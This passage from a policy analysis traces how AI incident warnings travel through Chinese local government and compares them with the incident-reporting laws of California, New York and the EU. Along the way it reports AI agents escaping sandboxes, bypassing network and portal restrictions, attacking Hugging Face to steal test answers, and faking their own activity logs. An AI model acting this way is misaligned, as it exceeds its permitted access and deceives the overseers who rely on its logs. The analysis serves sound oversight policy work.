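OpenAI's experience would not reassure them. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He has also sued it over the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which the complaint presents as proof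 of poor monitoring.

Chinese managers might also worry about embarrassing the country. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (August 2026) presented such escapes as an American problem and quoted experts who suspected that the companies' announcements were partly advertising. A Chinese developer that announced an escape would contradict that account. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did get out of a British government test environment, but an American security company, Frontier Security, disclosed it, according to The Straits Times. Managers would have much less to fear from a confidential report to a regulator than from a public announcement, provided that they trust the regulator to keep it confidential.

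The managers' best reason to report an incident is that somebody else may report it first. Hugging Face noticed the July attack, and a volunteer could have traced the wiki edits. The company behind the outside chatbot might find the Hangzhou model's questions in its records. If the managers think this is likely, they will want the authorities to hear their version first. But even a developer that discloses many incidents can be slow to do so. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the Australian authorities heard about it in September.

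### The district

Suppose the managers decide to report. On Tuesday afternoon one of them phones the district government, which ranks with a county.

The official who answers probably can't judge the danger. The September 2024 opinions on local emergency management tell local staff to check gas supplies, building sites, dykes, mine waste ponds and places prone to flooding or forest fires, but don't mention AI. To get more specialists, they propose hiring retired firefighters and encouraging staff to qualify as safety or fire engineers. These people would know what to do if the chlorine tank leaked, but if they were told that a model had consulted a chatbot without permission, they might ask whether anyone was injured and close the matter if nobody was.

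An official who doesn't understand a warning also has a reason to pass it on, because the city then becomes responsible for it. The greater risk may be that the warning loses its meaning on the way, even if no one lies. "Model got around its network restrictions to seek outside help" could reach the province as "network fault at a software company, now resolved."

Officials also have a financial reason to hope that the problem is small. Tong and Shen (2026), writing in the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, list what the city's districts offer AI companies:

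- Binjiang pays half the value of a contract with a local computing centre.
- Shangcheng pays up to 30% of the cost of computing services, to a maximum of 20 million yuan per company, and city vouchers can match that amount.
- Yuhang gives out vouchers for computing, models and training data.
- Gongshu, DeepSeek's home district, has two big computing clusters. Hangzhou Steel put 2.5 billion yuan into one and, with Alibaba, 15.8 billion into the other.

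A local official who has spent two years attracting AI companies will not want to report one of them to Beijing. A developer that stops training for a month will usually buy less computing, and one that finds its district troublesome can move to another across town.

### The city and the province

The city government may also own part of the company. In October 2026 the developer 01.AI secured hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). If such an investor held a stake in the imaginary developer, the city would hear about the incident as both regulator and shareholder.

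Officials outside Hangzhou have distorted facts when their careers depended on a number, as the death ceilings showed, and the practice continues. The political scientist Ling Chen describes local players buying export data to meet growth targets, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Playing down a vague incident at a favoured company would be much easier than inventing exports, though none of this proves that Hangzhou's officials would suppress a warning.

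On the other hand, Hangzhou is probably one of the better places in China to make such a report. China's first local regulation on AI-powered robots took effect there in May 2026, so some city officials have thought about how AI can go wrong. Those who handle the subsidies presumably know the companies too, and might learn more from a ten-minute call to an engineer they have met than from a formal report. Managers may also find it easier to confide in a familiar official than in a ministry. Officials have a career incentive as well, because the opinions of September 2024 call for promotion assessments to consider their records in preventing disasters and preparing for emergencies.

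But local officials may have little to inspect. Chinese developers train many of their most advanced models on hardware they reach through partners abroad, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). An official who visits the Hangzhou office might find only desks and laptops, and would have to rely on the company's account of what the model did.

The province can judge the report better than the district can, since it oversees several large developers and its cyberspace office already deals with serious cyber incidents. But the Hangzhou model seems to have damaged nothing, so the developer probably doesn't have to report to that office directly, and provincial officials depend on what the city sends them. A resolved network fault will not look urgent next to a flood or a factory fire. The province also benefits when its AI companies do well, so its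 interests are close to the city's.

### The ministries

The central agencies have the clearest political reason to want the report. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems (*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a 2026 memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute). After that speech, an official in Beijing who ignored a warning would find it hard to defend the decision if the model later caused harm.

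Beijing also has more people who could understand the warning. For example, ChinAI reports that in July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology released safety test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two high-risk. But companies are invited to register their own models for the academy's tests, so the tests are unlikely to reveal a training incident that a developer wants to keep quiet.

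Whether anyone acts on the Hangzhou report may depend on who reads it. The same academy gave loss of control a medium-low priority in late 2025. At about that time, a report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned that AI could threaten "even human survival" and described loss of control as a risk, according to AI Safety in China. An analyst who shares the academy's view might file the Hangzhou report without telling anyone more senior. A warning can therefore stop in Beijing too, although somebody there could find it again after a second incident.

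### Ways around local government

Large developers have other ways to reach the central government. The academy tests their models, and some of their staff have written with the scholars who draft model AI laws. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is another connection. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its experts include Xue Lan, an important adviser to the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. A chief scientist at a well-known company could raise a concern with one of them after a seminar, and the State Council might know within days.

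This informal route may be the main one. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's system for regulating its most advanced models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Informal contacts are fast and connect experts with each other. But the mid-sized developer in Hangzhou may not know anyone to call. Informal contacts also have no deadline and may leave no record, and the company still chooses what to mention.

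Central agencies can also find some dangers without help from developers. For example, the Ministry of State Security published its own guide to using the OpenClaw agent safely a week after the national computer emergency response centre warned about it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Neither body needed a report from a county, because anyone could download OpenClaw and examine it, but they cannot examine a model still in training this way.

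Cloud companies may be the most promising outside source of warnings, since a cloud firewall gave the first sign of trouble in the ROME case. A cloud company that saw the same pattern at several customers could warn the authorities even if none of the customers had understood it. But it would risk annoying its customers, and in the ROME case the cloud company and the developers both had ties to Alibaba.

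### How much would each reform help?

A simple calculation can show where reform would do the most good. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that:

- staff at the developer recognise an early sign of danger with a chance of 0.3;
- if they recognise it, the company reports it with a chance of 0.5;
- the district, the city and the province each pass the report on with a chance of 0.8.

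The chance that a sign reaches the central government is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 8%. Out of 100 early signs, staff recognise 30, companies report 15, and about 8 arrive. Of the 92 that don't arrive, 70 stop with the staff, 15 with the managers and only 7 with local officials.

| Change | Staff recognise the sign | Company reports it | Local levels pass it on | Reaches the centre |
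|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Companies report to the province | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Companies report to the centre | 0.3 | 0.5 | No local levels | 15% |
| Companies become more willing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 14% |
| More willing, and report to the centre | 0.3 | 0.9 | No local levels | 27% |
| Staff recognise twice as many signs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 15% |

Removing the local levels nearly doubles the number of warnings that reach Beijing, even though officials stop only 7 of the 100. Making companies more willing to report increases the number almost as much. The two reforms work much better together, because a direct line is of little use to a company that won't report, and without one, officials can still hold up a willing company's report.

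Reforms that only change what happens after staff recognize a warning sign can get at most 30% of signs to Beijing, because staff never notice the other 70%. Training, better logs and people who have time to read them would raise that limit. Automatic reporting would also help, but mostly with signs that somebody has defined in advance, as was the case with the pollution monitors.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, and they probably aren't. If the district, city and province all want to protect the same company, a report that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. In the extreme case, where every report that gets past one level gets past all three, they pass on 80% of reports rather than 51%. About 12% of signs then reach Beijing without any reform, and removing the local levels adds only 3 percentage points.

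Companies also differ. Suppose half are careful, with a 0.5 chance of recognising a sign and a 0.8 chance of reporting one they recognise, while for the careless half these chances are 0.1 and 0.2. If both groups produce equally many signs, the averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, and about 11% of the signs reach the central government. But 95% of the warnings come from the careful companies. The government would then hear mostly from the developers that worry it least, and could easily conclude that those that reported little were safe.

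A reform to one step could also change how people behave at another. If managers trust the district but fear the ministries, requiring them to report straight to Beijing could make them less willing to report at all. If the probability that they report fell from 0.5 to about 0.26, direct reporting would deliver no more warnings than the old system. A ministry that wants direct reports therefore has to convince companies that reporting honestly won't ruin them.

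The calculation also counts a report as a success even if it arrives garbled and three weeks late, and it leaves out the work of sorting real warnings from mistaken ones.

Finally, it leaves out the routes around local government. Suppose that cloud companies, outside testers and others together bring 10% of all early signs to the central government, whether or not the developer has noticed them. If these reports are independent of what the developer does, the share that arrives rises from 8% to 17%, slightly more than removing all three local levels would achieve. Adding the same outside route to the two reforms that together give 27% raises the share to 34%. That is above the 30% limit because outsiders can catch some of the signs that the developer's staff miss.

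## What do AI incident laws in California, New York and the European Union do differently?

A warning about the imaginary Hangzhou model would have to pass through the district, the city and the province to reach Beijing. A developer in California or the European Union reports directly to one designated office and can be fined for not reporting. But these laws require a much narrower range of things to be reported than China's law does, and they don't cover most early signs of AI danger.

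California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce this until August 2026. The EU Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets deadlines in days.

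| | China: Emergency Response Law | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any citizen or organisation | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | An emergency, or abnormal conditions that may lead to one | Three kinds of actual harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
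| Deadline | Immediately | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident puts life in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Local government, responsible department or designated institution | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
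| Penalty for silence | None clearly for companies; sanctions for officials if there was damage | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for the person reporting | None expressly for hazard reports | Ban on retaliation against certain safety staff | None in the Act; general labour law applies | EU whistleblower law, for reports of legal breaches |

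Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. A developer counts as large in California if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, or 3% of turnover.

### An attack below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of these definitions. OpenAI had been measuring how well its agents could break into computers, with some safeguards off and no internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days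 later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits reports to four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
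- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

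The attack hurt nobody, so only the fourth could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find it uncertain whether the attack meets any of its parts. The agents broke their restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide it. The hardest part to meet is the higher catastrophic risk, because an attack that did little financial damage is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

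Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer has to know whether a model was deceptive before the law requires a report, even though finding that out is a reason for having reports. The dates support their point, since outside investigators did not publish their finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs until late August, after Snow had spoken. That finding is fairly good evidence of deception, though the attack might still fail the test of catastrophic risk.

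The 24-hour rule is also narrow. It applies only when an event that already counts as one of the four kinds of *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it is mainly useful for preventing further deaths after a first one. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that a customer has used its model to plan a poisoning for Friday. SB 53 requires no report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone, though other laws might require one.

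New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but its law covers the same four kinds of incident. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered stolen weights, failed controls and models acting on their own, without requiring an injury, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law kept the 72-hour deadline but not the broader definition of an incident, which was probably more useful. Illinois has since passed a law with the same definition as California and New York.

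The EU Code would have handled the Hugging Face attack better. Its five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured, including cyberattacks that involve the model, theft of its weights and a model copying its own weights out. The deadlines also apply when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, so the developer can't wait for proof. However, EU law mainly regulates models on the European market, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased, so OpenAI could have argued that the rules didn't cover that model.

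### Danger found before release

None of these laws clearly requires an incident report when the engineer discovers that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the discovery is a test result and nobody has been hurt.

The laws also require other disclosures that could reveal such results. When a large developer releases a new model in California, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but it may do so on the day of release, which leaves the state no time to react. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a fuller report on the model's risks and safeguards before it goes on the market. This is closer to what the engineer would want, but it still depends on the managers describing the result honestly.

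SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. This is one of the law's best ideas, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone else sees it. But the summary covers only assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that depends on an assessment gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones if the law sets no minimum standard. The Chinese duty to report what one finds has a similar weakness.

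The EU also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of it becoming clear that it will. The AI Office then knows that a powerful model exists and whom to ask about it, although the notice doesn't reveal dangerous results.

These laws cover near misses less well. If the Hangzhou incident had happened in San Francisco, SB 53 would probably not require a report. Neither California nor New York covers a hospital agent that a technician stops before it deletes patient records. The EU has a separate duty for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but the Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code mentions near misses only as background to include in a report on a serious incident.

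European and American rules differ most clearly on stolen model weights. A signatory of the EU Code must report a serious theft within five days. In California, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report a theft until it leads to a death or an injury, which may be a year later.

Article 60 of the Chinese law could cover all of these cases if officials interpret "abnormal conditions" broadly, but China has no clear penalty for a company that ignores this duty. California and New York impose a narrow reporting duty with a modest penalty for violating it.

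### A direct line and a promise

None of the three foreign laws requires developers to report incidents through local government. In the invented figures for Hangzhou, removing the local levels nearly doubled the share of warnings that reached the central government. Direct reporting also makes responsibility easier to trace, because an office that received a report can't blame a district for losing it.

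The recipient must also be able to understand and use the report. A Californian incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. An official could not tell from this how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the developer took to notice. New York may do better over time because its new office can write detailed rules. California also restricts its internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. This protects trade secrets, but Arnold and Llerena worry that such limits could keep important findings from the federal government, which would lead the response to a national security threat.

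The EU also promises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a sanction. It cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

Without this promise, a manager at the Hangzhou developer might accept that a report is sensible and still refuse to sign anything that reads like a confession. But the promise doesn't give the developer immunity. A regulator could still use the facts in the report to help show that the developer had been careless, and an injured person might use them in court. China's cybersecurity incident measures go further in one respect, because they let officials reduce or waive the penalty for a company that took precautions and reported on time. California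 offers neither protection, though it exempts incident reports from its public records law, which spares the company some embarrassment.

### The engineer's position abroad

California protects employees in certain jobs much better than the Emergency Response Law does. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law still protects employees who turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent the disclosure, and an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

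*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the pathogen test would qualify, but a programmer who saw the result on a shared screen would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

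New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer is creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It bans the dismissal of whistleblowers and makes the employer prove that any punishment had another cause. In some cases, including imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go to the press. It protects only reports of breaches, which is a weakness because a frightening test result may not be a breach.

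### Little enforcement so far

California keeps incident reports confidential, so it is hard to tell whether any developer has filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined figures each year from 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

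The public disputes have been about published documents rather than incident reports. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim that it had broken the law when it released a coding model. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

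California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, but the complaint relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the figure is right, his investigation uncovered far more than SB 53's reporting requirements had visibly produced, though only after the attack and without details of those incidents.

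OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) listed ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California still had to do.

The federal government could also override the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, which The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) expected to hit California hardest. An order alone can't repeal a state statute, but a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives could do more. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, according to Law360's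 *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would partly replace those laws by requiring large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the autumn of 2026, and the main court fight was over Colorado's law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Even without an override, the new office created by New York's Act may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, Davis Polk notes.

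### What could move from China to other countries?

The Chinese law requires everyone to report. In California, members of the public may report an incident but don't have to, and the state can choose whether to read their reports. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, but SB 53 did not require Hugging Face to tell the state anything. Article 60 would require a Chinese company in the same position to report immediately.

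A duty on every citizen to report incidents would be hard to adopt elsewhere. American courts would worry about forcing people to incriminate themselves, and an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox might refuse to talk. But both America and Europe already impose reporting duties on particular groups, such as banks that see suspicious payments. A legislature could do the same for cloud companies, outside testers and firms that an AI agent has attacked. Leaving out ordinary citizens would lose little information, because they seldom see the inside of an AI developer.

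The bans on telling others to misreport and on obstructing their reports would be the easiest of the Chinese provisions to copy. California's SB 53 forbids gagging contracts, retaliation and misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specifically forbid a manager to tell an engineer to leave an escape out of the incident log. American workplace safety rules already bar employers from discouraging injury reports. The bans might even work better in California than in China, because a Californian prosecutor doesn't answer to the manager of an AI company, and a dismissed engineer can go to court without the prosecutor's help. The drafters would need an exception for honest legal advice, because a ban on hinting that someone should misreport could otherwise catch a lawyer who correctly tells a client that no report is due.

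China's speed of action after a report is much harder to copy. The county that receives the report is part of a government that can restrict equipment and halt business activities during an emergency. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to stop a training run. The European Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, but those powers are meant for models on the market.

Another country could let its regulator halt a particular model for a few days, with a judge reviewing the order soon afterwards. Health inspectors already close restaurants this way. The review would slow the process a little, but it would give developers some assurance that an honest report won't lead to an indefinite shutdown. The Chinese version is faster partly because courts and the press restrain officials less, which also makes outsiders less likely to find out when an official with a stake in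 the company decides to do nothing.
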